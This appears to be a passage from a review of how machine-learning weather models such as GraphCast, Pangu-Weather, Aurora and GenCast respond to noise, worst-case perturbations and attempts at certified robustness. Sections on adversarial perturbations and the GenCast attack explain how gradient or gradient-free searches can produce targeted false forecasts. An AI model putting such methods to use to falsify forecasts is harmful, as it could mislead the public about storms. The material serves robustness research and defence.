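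Independent noise also disrupts the physical relations between variables, such as the near balance between pressure differences and wind outside the tropics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on Pangu-Weather in which random perturbations that preserved such balances gave better probability forecasts than independent noise.

### Hurricane Florence

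Lizerbram and colleagues started FourCastNetv2 from ERA5 data for 13 September 2018, the day before Hurricane Florence reached North Carolina, and forecast the next 84 hours. They tested random noise of 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50% of a standard deviation, with 30 runs at each level. They took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the storm's centre and measured its average distance from the true centre.

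The track error stayed low and stable with noise of up to 10%. It rose once noise reached 20%, but even at 50% the forecast storm generally moved in the right direction. The forecast storm was too weak and faded too early at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause this error. Comparing the noisy forecasts only with the clean forecast would not have revealed it, because the clean forecast had the same error.

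Biased noise had a much stronger effect. Whenever $\alpha$ was above zero, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that the model's input scaling, which uses fixed averages from the training data, passes the offset on to the network, where it grows. But the smallest bias they tried was 2% of each variable's mean. That is an error of about 20 hectopascals everywhere on Earth for sea-level pressure, which averages about 1,013 hectopascals, and nearly 6 degrees for surface temperature in kelvins. They did not test smaller errors, such as the half a degree by which a badly calibrated satellite might be wrong.

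Researchers replaced a machine-learning weather model's whole starting state with random numbers drawn from four different distributions. After 84 hours, the sea-level pressure maps were smooth and looked like weather. Most other variables also became smooth, but surface pressure kept much of its initial noise. Relative humidity at a height of about 16 kilometres was negative in places, which is physically impossible.

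The hurricane results are good evidence that moderate independent noise did not ruin this track forecast. Because they come from one storm and one starting time, they are weak evidence about hurricanes in general, especially those whose path depends on a small difference in the surrounding winds.

### Long rollouts from noise and from a cat picture

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, with stronger noise and much longer forecasts, in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. They added independent noise of one standard deviation, twice the highest level in the Florence study, and then of ten standard deviations. They compared each noisy rollout with a clean one from the same date, inspected the maps, and calculated how much variation the forecasts contained at each wavelength. The table gives the results for five models. SFNO is the type of network that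 FourCastNetv2 uses, and Aurora is a large model from Microsoft.

| Model | Noise of 1 standard deviation | Noise of 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Returns to realistic weather | Error levels off |
| SFNO | Returns to realistic weather | Error grows rapidly |
| Pangu-Weather | Noise shrinks, but the weather becomes unrealistic | Error levels off, after a longer delay |
| AIFS | Maps stay badly disturbed | Error levels off |
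| GraphCast | Error grows exponentially, maps badly disturbed | Not reported |

Noise did not cause all of the failures. GraphCast, designed for ten-day forecasts, also broke down without added noise, typically after eight to eleven months. AIFS's noise-free forecasts of the 500-hectopascal surface broke down near the poles after about 25 days.

The error can level off without the model recovering the original forecast, because two rollouts with completely different but realistic weather for the same season also differ by a roughly constant amount. A level error also does not guarantee realistic weather. AIFS's error levelled off after the strongest noise, but when Lehmann and colleagues started AIFS from pure noise, its maps stayed noisy and without structure.

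Over the first ten days, the error fell as the model removed the noise, then rose as the noisy and clean forecasts developed different weather. The minimum error matters more to a weather service than the error a year later, because it is the closest the noisy forecast ever gets to the clean one.

Aurora was the most stable model, so Lehmann and colleagues gave it harder starting states. In one, the noise was correlated over about 10 grid points, or 2.5 degrees. In another, they replaced the surface and atmospheric variables with a picture of a cat. In both cases Aurora produced realistic weather for the season within about 50 steps. That is more than 12 days, which is too late for an ordinary ten-day forecast.

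This weather was not copied from the training archive. Five rollouts, each started from different pure noise, produced five different sequences of weather. Lehmann and colleagues also searched the archive for the day most similar to each forecast. The best match was hardly closer than the second best, whereas a memorised day would have been clearly closer than the rest.

Aurora did much worse with random values in its fixed maps of land, soil type and terrain height, which noise tests usually leave unchanged. Its forecasts degenerated even though the weather inputs were correct. A small version of Aurora trained without these maps stayed stable, so the weakness comes from having learned to rely on them.

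The date had a similar effect. When Aurora and AIFS were given the weather of 1 January with the date 1 June, both models' forecasts moved to June conditions within days. A software fault that attaches the wrong date to an accurate analysis could therefore ruin a forecast, even from a model that passes a severe noise test.

### Why small-scale noise disappears

The models start removing noise almost immediately. In the 2023 experiments, Pangu-Weather lost much of the energy in wind patterns smaller than about 500 kilometres during the first day, most of it in the first 24-hour step, and then the loss stopped. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found the same effect when searching for changes to GraphCast's starting state that would improve its forecasts. Fine-grained noise can build up in such a search because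 the model damps it in the first step, so it barely affects the forecast error. They added a penalty on small-scale noise to prevent this buildup.

Training to minimise squared error is one likely reason. Let $a$ be the departure from the seasonal average at the start, for weather patterns of a given size, and let $y$ be the departure one step later. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. If the model forecasts $ka$, its mean squared error is

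$$E^2 = 1 - 2k\rho + k^2,$$

which is smallest when $k = \rho$. Large weather systems change slowly, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and training favours keeping them almost unchanged. Small patterns are short-lived. If $\rho$ is 0.2 for them, the best model keeps only a fifth of any small-scale pattern at each step, whether it is real or noise. After two steps 4% is left. Independent noise consists almost entirely of small-scale patterns, so most of it vanishes.

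Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), name two further causes of smooth forecasts. Some networks have too few weights to represent all the detail, and some do their internal calculations on a coarser grid than the one used for their input and output.

These reasons don't explain why GraphCast and AIFS keep so much noise. One possible reason is that both calculate a change and add it to the current state, so any noise in that state carries over unless the calculated change cancels it. When Lehmann and colleagues trained a small Aurora to predict changes, its long rollouts became unstable, but a small SFNO trained the same way produced better forecasts. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS, so the explanation is untested for those models.

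### Insensitivity and robustness

A forecast that always repeats the seasonal average is unaffected by noise, but it also can't respond to an approaching hurricane. The formula above shows how a noise test can mislead in less extreme cases too. Random errors of size $s$ in the starting state add $k^2s^2$ to the squared error, so a weaker response always means a smaller loss from noise. The table uses $\rho$ = 0.9 and noise of half a standard deviation.

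| Response $k$ | Clean error | Error with noise | Loss due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seasonal average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The model with the largest loss has the smallest error, with and without noise. Ranking the models by their loss would reverse the order.

The learned models in use are far from this extreme. In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 dates by adjusting only its starting state, so its forecasts must depend strongly on that state. The same adjusted states cut Pangu-Weather's average error by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, so the 86% does not measure how wrong the original starting states were.

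Researchers also check whether differences between starting states grow as fast in a learned model as they would in the real atmosphere. The atmosphere can't be rerun from a different starting state, so they compare learned models with detailed physics-based ones.

### The debate over small-scale error growth

In physics-based models, tiny errors grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and other areas of rising, condensing air. They spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. Researchers call this the butterfly effect. If the real atmosphere behaves this way, each improvement in measurements would extend forecasts by less than the last, up to a fixed limit.

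In 2023, Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this growth. They made five slightly different starting states using ECMWF's estimates of its analysis error, and ran Pangu-Weather and ICON, a German physics-based model, from each. They then repeated the runs with the differences reduced to a thousandth of their original size. They measured the forecasts' spread by the variance of the wind about nine kilometres up.

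When the starting states differed by normal amounts, Pangu-Weather and ICON broadly agreed. Pangu-Weather's spread shrank during the first day and then grew at a realistic rate, and after three days its variance was about half of ICON's. When the starting differences were tiny, ICON's spread grew very rapidly within hours, but Pangu-Weather's variance only tripled in three days. It ended up about 100,000 times too small, so the wind differences were some 300 times too small.

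The result has largely held for newer models. In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with Pangu-Weather and five other models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth, while GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, showed some. But the differences in those four models appeared evenly across the map, rather than mainly in rainy areas, and came from numerical noise in the computation. In FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. After two days, the differences in all the models grew at about the same rate as in ICON.

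Chen and colleagues examined four models that produce ensembles from internal random noise, including GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS. In all four, differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time and grew realistically there. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the variance of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and never caught up. The other three started with about as much variance as weather at that scale allows, so the experiment could not show whether they would reproduce the fast growth of a smaller error. Like both studies by Selz and Craig, this one used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America.

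Researchers disagree about why small errors grow slowly in these networks. Selz and Craig suspect that the networks can't learn how very small errors grow because the analyses used for training always contain errors of normal size. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same slow growth in networks they had trained on simulation output, which contains no analysis errors. They argue that the growth is slow because training data leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest.

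To test this idea, they trained 12 networks with the same design on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. Networks that received only the slow variables showed no butterfly effect, but those that received both sets of variables did, even though they were also trained to minimise squared error. This is good evidence that squared-error training alone does not cause the slow growth.

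The networks with complete data also forecast the slow variables much worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With one-hour steps, small differences grew rapidly, much as in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. They therefore regard the missing growth as an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather and a defect for studying how the atmosphere works. The Pangu-Weather comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96 because a one-hour model runs 24 times for each day of forecast, and the errors it adds at every step could explain part of the drop in useful forecast length.

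The missing error growth probably matters little for ordinary faults in today's systems. According to the 2023 study, the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to 10 to 20% of their present size, although it may matter sooner in the tropics and in some extreme weather. But anyone who uses a learned model to estimate the harm from a very small error, such as a slight fault in one instrument, could get an estimate that is far too low.

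### What a passed test shows

A model that passes a random-noise test can cope with errors of the kind and size that the testers added. Most published tests added independent errors that average out to zero. Data assimilation removes much of this error before an analysis-based model starts. Perturbations that resemble real analysis errors, like those in the 2023 comparison with ICON, are a more relevant test, and Pangu-Weather handled them reasonably well. But random perturbations rarely come close to the most damaging combination of changes.

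A model that passes can also have a hidden fault. Suppose it turns a meaningless starting state into realistic weather unrelated to the actual weather. In the formula, this means $k$ = 1 and $\rho$ = 0, which gives an error of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Using the seasonal average instead of a forecast gives an error of 1.00, so the realistic-looking forecast has a 41% larger error.

GraphCast's disturbed maps would at least alert a forecaster. FourCastNetv2's sea-level pressure maps looked normal three and a half days into a forecast started from pure noise, and the noisy surface pressure and negative humidity were among the few visible signs of trouble. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest limiting humidity to between 0 and 100%. This would make the output physically possible but remove one of the clues that the input was wrong. A weather centre that adopts the limit should record every value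 it corrects.

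## Worst-case errors and mathematical guarantees

Harmful perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on provably stable neural networks. A simple forecast model with 10,000 inputs shows why.

### Average and worst-case growth

Suppose the model is linear, so doubling an input change doubles its effect. Suppose also that every input change is a combination of 10,000 independent patterns, and that the model multiplies one pattern by 30 and halves the other 9,999.

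Random noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so only about a hundredth of its size lies in the growing one. The forecast turns this part into 0.3 of the noise's original size and shrinks the rest to 0.5. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squares add:

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2+9{,}999\times 0.5^2}{10{,}000}}\approx\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.58$$

After one forecast, noise shrinks to about 58% of its original size, while a perturbation of the same initial size in the growing direction becomes 30 times larger. The perturbation is then about 51 times as large as the noise.

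Running more random trials hardly helps. In this example, about one random perturbation in 250 grows at all, and about one in ten billion doubles in size. Lizerbram and colleagues made thirty runs at each noise level for Hurricane Florence. The same number of runs here would have an 11% chance of including any perturbation that grows, and practically no chance of revealing the 30-fold growth.

The gap can be wider in models with more inputs, because with $n$ inputs, worst-case growth can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the typical growth of random noise. That limit is 100 in the example and about 22,000 for GraphCast, whose two starting states hold some 470 million values. The actual gap depends on how many patterns grow and how fast, so researchers have to compute it for each model.

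### Singular vectors

Real forecast models are not linear, but they respond almost linearly to small changes over a short period. Let $x$ be the starting state, $\delta$ a small change to it and $f$ the forecast. Then $f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx A\delta$ for some matrix $A$, and the largest possible growth is

$$\sigma_1=\max_{\delta\neq 0}\frac{\|A\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The $\delta$ that reaches this maximum is the leading singular vector, and $\sigma_1$ is its singular value. The second singular vector is the fastest-growing pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example above, one singular value is 30 and the other 9,999 are 0.5.

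The answer depends on the norm $\|\cdot\|$, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Meteorologists usually choose a norm based on energy. Apart from a small term for surface pressure, it is

$$\|\delta\|^2=\frac12\sum\left(u^2+v^2+\frac{c_p}{T_r}T^2\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the changes in the two wind components, $T$ is the change in temperature, $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air and $T_r$ is a reference temperature of 270 kelvins. With these constants, an error of 1 °C counts as much as a wind error of about 1.9 metres per second. Humidity does not appear in the formula, so this norm cannot show how harmful a humidity error is.

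Scientists building ECMWF's ensemble system introduced singular vectors in the 1990s, long before learned forecast models existed. They needed ensemble members that differed in ways that would affect the weather, and random noise often shrinks or takes days to organise into weather patterns. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (Winkler and Denhard, 2025) recounts this history and cites a 2022 study by Selz and colleagues in which adding singular vectors to the starting uncertainty shortened the predictable period by about a day.

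Forecasters have also used singular vectors to decide where extra measurements would help most. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project for Typhoon Jangmi in 2008, in which the singular vectors reflected the influence of distant pressure systems on the storm.

### Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbations

The linear approximation breaks down for larger changes and longer forecasts. In 2003 Mu and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the full model, the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP). It is the solution of

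$$\max_{\delta}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_{D_1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{D_2}\le\varepsilon$$

Here $D_2$ is the region where the starting state may change, $D_1$ is the region where the forecast matters, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change. For example, $D_1$ might be a box around a typhoon's expected position in five days, and $D_2$ might be most of the western North Pacific.

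A singular vector has the same shape whatever the limit $\varepsilon$ on perturbation size, because doubling a perturbation in a linear model doubles its effect. The shape of a CNOP can depend on $\varepsilon$. The pattern that grows fastest while it is tiny may stop growing early, so a different pattern can cause a larger forecast error when $\varepsilon$ is larger.

Finding CNOPs with physics-based models takes a lot of computation because the search repeats the forecast many times. Pu and colleagues report that earlier work on tropical cyclones typically covered forecasts of less than 48 hours. They used the learned model FuXi to extend the calculation to five days, and the resulting perturbations also grew quickly in a physics-based model.

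### How an adversarial perturbation differs

An attacker faces almost the same mathematical problem. To produce a false forecast of high winds over London, Imgrund and colleagues search for the input changes that maximise the lowest forecast wind speed in a box between 51 and 52 degrees north and within one degree of the Greenwich meridian. This pushes up the forecast wind at every grid point in the box.

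| | Singular vector | CNOP | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fastest growth in a linear approximation | Largest departure from the original forecast | A particular false forecast |
| Size limit | None needed, since only relative growth matters | One budget, usually for total energy | Often a separate limit for each variable, to resemble normal error |
| Usual purpose | Building ensembles, placing extra measurements | The same, and studying the limits of prediction | Misleading forecast users, or testing a model |

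None of the three necessarily makes the forecast worse. A conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) moves the forecast as far as possible from the original one, but the original may be wrong, so the change could make the forecast more accurate. Vonich and Hakim used a similar search to improve GraphCast's forecasts.

A steered forecast is harder to achieve than a merely different one. In the linear approximation, let the vector $g$ describe the attacker's aim, for example the wind at one grid point. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ on the total change, the best choice is

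$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{A^Tg}{\|A^Tg\|}$$

which moves the target by $\varepsilon\|A^Tg\|$. This is at most $\sigma_1\varepsilon\|g\|$, and it reaches that maximum only if the growing pattern produces exactly the effect that the attacker wants. In the example with 10,000 directions, an attacker whose aim matches the growing pattern gets a factor of 30, but one whose aim is unrelated to it gets 0.5. A large singular value is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't mean that an attacker can produce any forecast at any place.

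The two size limits also permit different changes. A limit on total energy allows the entire change to be in the wind at one height, whereas Imgrund and colleagues limit the standard deviation of the changes to each variable separately. Their limit still allows some concentration in space. For instance, changes confined to 1% of the grid can be ten times as large as changes spread over the whole globe.

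Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, argue that real attackers care more about avoiding detection than about keeping their changes small. The paper therefore allows any change that does not raise a given detector's alarm rate. This can permit stronger attacks than a fixed limit on size, because in some systems a carefully shaped signal can grow without being detected. Any worst-case result therefore holds only for the limit the researchers placed on the attack.

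### Computing gradients

Each of these searches requires knowing how the forecast responds to every input value. The expression $A^Tg$ gives all these responses at once, whereas changing one value at a time and rerunning the model would take some 470 million forecasts for GraphCast. In numerical weather prediction, the adjoint model, which is code that traces effects back to the starting state, computes $A^Tg$. Scientists have to update this code whenever the forecast model changes.

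Standard machine-learning software can calculate how a learned model's forecast responds to small changes in the starting state. A network is a chain of simple operations with known derivatives. The software runs the forecast, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards from the output, multiplying by the derivative of each operation in turn. Training uses this calculation to adjust the network's weights. To find the effect of the starting state, researchers keep the weights fixed and continue the calculation back to the input. Laloyaux and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the adjoint model that 4D-Var uses.

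Vonich and Hakim used this method on GraphCast. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 analysis, calculated the gradient of its error, moved the starting state a small step in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated the procedure from the new state. An attacker would follow the same steps with a different aim. Vonich and Hakim used a version of GraphCast with a coarser grid of 1 degree because longer forecasts need more memory to store intermediate results. They warn that such searches can work poorly when the error depends on the input in a complicated way. A failed search is thus weak evidence that no harmful perturbation exists.

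The gradient describes the network's response, which can differ from the atmosphere's. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) summarises a comparison of GraphCast's gradients with those of a physics-based model, MPAS-A. GraphCast's gradients showed false sensitivity at the location of the perturbation, lacked the expected pattern upstream, and overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. An attack on moisture could therefore work on GraphCast even if the same change would matter little in the atmosphere.

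### Finding growing perturbations without gradients

Winkler and Denhard, of the German weather service, found growing perturbations by running the forecast model forwards only. Their method, named after the Arnoldi algorithm, starts with a random perturbation $v$ of size $h$. They run the model with and without it and take the difference,

$$f(x+hv)-f(x)\approx hAv$$

The difference contains more of the growing patterns than $v$ did, because the forecast has amplified them and damped the others. Removing any part of the difference that lies along directions already tried, then rescaling the rest, gives the next perturbation. After $m$ rounds, a small $m$ by $m$ table describes how the model acts on the $m$ directions. The singular vectors of this table, converted back into weather maps, approximate those of the full model.

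They applied the method to the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather every day from December 2024 to February 2025, changing wind and temperature north of 35 degrees. With eight random patterns and 12 rounds, they explored 96 of about 13 million directions, using roughly a hundred one-day forecasts. The perturbations were small, equivalent to about 0.2 metres per second in each wind component and 0.1 °C at every point if spread evenly.

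In Pangu-Weather, random noise shrank sharply in the first forecast step and took about four days to regain its original size, while perturbations from the Arnoldi method grew from the start. In one spectrum from Winkler and Denhard, for 15 January 2025, slightly less than a third of the 96 singular values were above 1, and the largest stood out clearly from the rest. The model's strong damping of random noise therefore does not mean that it damps every small change.

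The growing perturbations had a meteorological structure, with temperature changes concentrated near the ground and wind changes in the jet streams. In a global run, the changes disappeared from the tropics and became concentrated in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, although nothing in the method required this. Random noise developed similar patterns after two days, but by then it was much weaker.

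The study shows that someone who can run a model can find growing perturbations without its gradients. It does not establish Pangu-Weather's worst case, because it searched only 96 of 13 million directions, and a longer search could find faster growth. The leading perturbations grew at similar rates, which Winkler and Denhard attribute partly to the small number of directions.

Anand and Pappas found a similar result for a small network that forecasts single series, such as a customer's electricity use. Their attacks exploited the network's almost linear response and needed no access to the network. These attacks caused at least 33% more error than a standard gradient-based attack, but the gradient-based attack took small steps, which may have made it a weak comparison.

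### Lipschitz bounds

A search can only show that an error is at least a certain size. Certified robustness requires the opposite, a proof that no change within the budget can cause a larger error than stated. The simplest proof uses a Lipschitz bound, a number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. In the linear example the smallest valid $L$ is 30.

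A bound of this kind could guarantee that small input changes will not trigger a false warning. If the forecast wind is 20 metres per second and the weather service issues a warning at 25, no input change smaller than $5/L$ can trigger one. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate proves stability, not correctness. If a forecast wrongly predicts a calm day, the certificate only proves that it will remain wrong after small changes to the input.

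The difficulty is that bounds multiply when one operation follows another. If a six-hour step has a bound of 1.5, then 40 steps, or ten days, have a bound of

$$1.5^{40}\approx 11\text{ million}$$

The proof would then guarantee only that an error of a thousandth of a degree stays within 11,000 degrees. By comparison, an error that doubles every day grows about 1,000-fold in ten days. In the warning example, the certificate would cover only changes of less than a millionth of a metre per second. Bounds also multiply across the layers within each step, so if each of GraphCast's 16 processing layers had a bound of 1.5, the bound for one six-hour step would be about 660.

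Multiplying the bounds for each step gives such large numbers because it assumes that the worst output of each step is also the worst input for the next. Suppose odd-numbered steps multiply pattern A by 1.5 and pattern B by 0.5, and even-numbered steps do the reverse. Each pair of steps then multiplies both patterns by 0.75, so 40 steps shrink any perturbation to 0.3% of its original size, even though the product of the bounds is 11 million.

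For some networks, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds gives no finite bound. Pangu-Weather is a transformer, a type of network whose attention layers use the input to decide how strongly to combine different parts of it. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs. Proving a bound would require restricting the inputs to a realistic range or replacing the attention layers.

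Exact verification treats the whole network as a system of constraints, which avoids the loose bounds that multiplication gives. But for common types of network this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Faster verifiers solve a simplified problem and give weaker bounds.

Designers can also build the guarantee into the network by forcing every layer to have a bound of 1, which gives the whole network a bound of 1 regardless of its depth. In an image-recognition example from Brau and colleagues, a perturbation of about 0.07 changed an ordinary network's answer, while a network built this way had a certified radius of about 0.24. This works for images because a slightly altered picture of a cat should still get the same label, but two slightly different states of the atmosphere can lead to very different weather.

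A certificate also depends on correct arithmetic. The theorems apply to exact numbers, but computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a certification program that, because of a flaw, certified 98.42% of test images at a given budget even though attacks within that budget succeeded. Rounding could matter for weather models too, since Selz and Craig found that it caused much of the fast error growth in FourCastNetv2 and NeuralGCM.

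### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a model without access to its internal workings. The user runs the model many times, adding fresh random noise to the input each time. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to issue a warning, the smoothed system gives the majority answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy inputs, so it can hardly alter the share of runs that give each answer.

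The standard guarantee comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy runs give the majority answer, then for two possible answers no change smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the majority. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 10% of each variable's normal variation and 99% agreement, the limit is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23.

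This limit applies to the total change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who alters more values must therefore alter each one less to stay within the limit. The table shows the limit for surface temperature, which has a global standard deviation of about 20 °C.

| Temperature values altered equally | Largest certified change to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 °C |
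| 100 | 0.47 °C |
| 10,000 | 0.047 °C |
| 1 million (the whole map) | 0.005 °C |

The guarantee protects well against a large change at one grid point but hardly at all against a slight shift at every point. It may not cover even a single altered weather station, because data assimilation spreads the station's influence over many grid values. To cover the station directly, the user would have to add the noise to the measurements and repeat the assimilation for each noisy version.

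The computing is demanding but possible. To establish 99% agreement with 99.9% confidence, a weather service needs at least about 690 noisy forecasts. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, so this would take up to about 11 hours on one chip, or a minute on 690 chips. Guarantees for a million locations at once would need about 2,060 forecasts. But if the noisy forecasts are divided, the certified limit is close to zero. They are most likely to be divided when a storm is near the warning threshold, which is also when a small falsification could matter most.

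The forecast model must also work well with noisy input. GraphCast's maps remained badly disturbed when Lehmann and colleagues added noise of one standard deviation. Less noise would harm the forecast less but would also shrink the certified limit.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, extended smoothing to forecasts that give a range of numbers with probabilities. Let $G_x$ be the smoothed probability distribution for one forecast value, and let $W_1$ be the average distance between the matching percentiles of two such distributions. For very small changes they proved that

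$$\frac{W_1(G_x,\,G_{x+\delta})}{\|\delta\|}\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G_x(r))\big)\,dr$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve. If the forecast distribution is itself a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the right-hand side is simply $s/\sigma$. For a temperature forecast with a spread of 3 °C and noise of 0.1, the bound is 30 °C per unit of total change. Altering one surface temperature in the input by 0.2 °C is a change of 0.01 units, so it could move the forecast by at most about 0.3 °C. Altering all 470 million inputs by a thousandth of their normal variation is a change of about 22 units. At the same rate, the bound would be some 650 °C.

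The proof covers each forecast value separately. It does not limit how the values change together, so many small permitted changes could still add up to a different storm track.

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a collection of daily business series. It usually reduced the damage from moderate and strong attacks but sometimes made results slightly worse under weak ones. Training the network on noisy data helped against attacks of every strength and tended to improve ordinary forecasts, but it gives no guarantee on its own. These networks forecast one series at a time, so the results are only weak evidence about a global weather model.

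### Certified results on weather and similar data

In 2025 Imgrund and colleagues wrote that certifiably robust models were not yet available for weather forecasting. The closest results since then do not provide such a model.

*GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes certified forecasts for several kinds of data, including a standard set of weather time series. The certificate bounds how far a forecast can violate constraints on the output, such as physical laws, when the input contains noise of a given size. It does not rule out false forecasts, because a forecast can satisfy every constraint and still put a storm in the wrong place. The reported certification rates are also inconsistent, with at least 92% in the text but an average of 69% for the weather data in the results table.

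Image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, is closer to weather forecasting because its output is a whole map. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives a guaranteed minimum score for the whole map under any attack within the budget, for networks with a known Lipschitz bound. The calculation is fast because it allows every output change of size $L\varepsilon$, but no input change could produce many of these, so the guarantee is pessimistic. A similar certificate for a weather map would be pessimistic for the same reason at every step of the rollout.

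Researchers have certified numerical forecasts for small problems. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) certifies forecasts from medical records that track 35 quantities for up to 48 hours. The certificate guarantees that the prediction error stays within a relative tolerance of 0.1 and an absolute tolerance of 0.01 when the inputs change by up to a set limit, between 0.05 and 0.2 in scaled units. The researchers could not certify any normally trained network, even though some withstood attacks. Networks trained for certification did much better and lost little accuracy when the limit was moderate. An operational weather model would therefore probably need to be retrained for certification, and it has millions of times more inputs than these networks.

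*Concave Certificates* (2026) offers a tighter bound than the Lipschitz one because it accounts for how a network's response can level off as the input change grows. Its experiment used traffic data from Madrid and a network with only two inputs. As training reduced the network's error, all three measured certificates rose, which indicates greater sensitivity to noise. The network became more accurate partly by responding more strongly to its input.

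### The growth that a guarantee must allow

For weather, some of this sensitivity is unavoidable. Suppose two possible states of the atmosphere differ by $d$ today and will really differ by $Gd$ on the forecast date. If a model has a Lipschitz bound $L$, its two forecasts can differ by at most $Ld$. When $L$ is smaller than $G$, at least one of the forecasts must therefore have an error of at least

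$$\frac{(G-L)\,d}{2}$$

If the difference between two weather states doubles every day, 0.1 °C becomes 3.2 °C in five days. A model with a bound of 1, which cannot amplify differences in its input, would give two forecasts no more than 0.1 °C apart, so at least one would be wrong by 1.55 °C or more. Forcing the model to be this stable would make it inaccurate even when nobody had tampered with the data.

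A useful guarantee has to let small differences grow at least as fast as they do in the atmosphere, which limits how far ahead it can help. If differences double every day, a bound that exactly matched the atmosphere would let 0.1 °C grow to 0.2 °C in one day, which is still a strong guarantee. After ten days it would allow 102 °C, more than the temperature ever varies at most places. True differences stop growing once they are as large as ordinary differences in weather, but a Lipschitz bound does not account for this. The bound would also have to be looser still, because daily doubling is only an average and the bound has to cover the most unstable patterns on the most unstable days.

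Guarantees are therefore most promising for forecasts of a day or two. Even for these forecasts, researchers would have to use physics-based models to estimate how much the atmosphere itself can amplify errors in the worst case.

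## Experiments with adversarial inputs

Nobody has certified the robustness of a global weather model, so evidence about worst-case errors comes from attacks. An attack can show that an error of a given size is possible, but it cannot rule out a larger one.

### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model. They assume an attacker who wants a particular false forecast for a particular region, such as a wrong wind forecast that costs somebody money, an invented hurricane that causes panic, or a forecast of calm weather that leaves people unprepared for a real storm.

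The attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the network's full structure and weights. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because the developers of most leading weather models publish both. Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn from the forecasts a weather service issues. Such attacks usually need far more than 1,000 trials, and even 1,000 would take 500 days with one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a copy of the model on its published forecasts, but this would also be slow.

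The attacker can alter any variable at any height and grid point in both of GenCast's starting states, within the limit on each variable's standard deviation. The changes must also average to zero, so the attacker cannot warm the whole map.

### Why GenCast is hard to differentiate

GenCast makes each 12-hour forecast by refining random noise in 40 passes through its network. A two-day forecast takes 160 passes, each starting from the result of the one before. Computing a gradient through all 160 would require the intermediate results of every pass, and Imgrund and colleagues judge this infeasible. GenCast's developers had the same problem when training the network and solved it by training on single passes.

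The randomness also makes the search harder, because an input change that produces a storm with one draw of the noise may do little with another. A pass can change the forecast substantially while the noise is strong, but makes only small corrections once most of the noise is gone. A gradient calculated from one randomly chosen pass therefore varies a lot between attempts.

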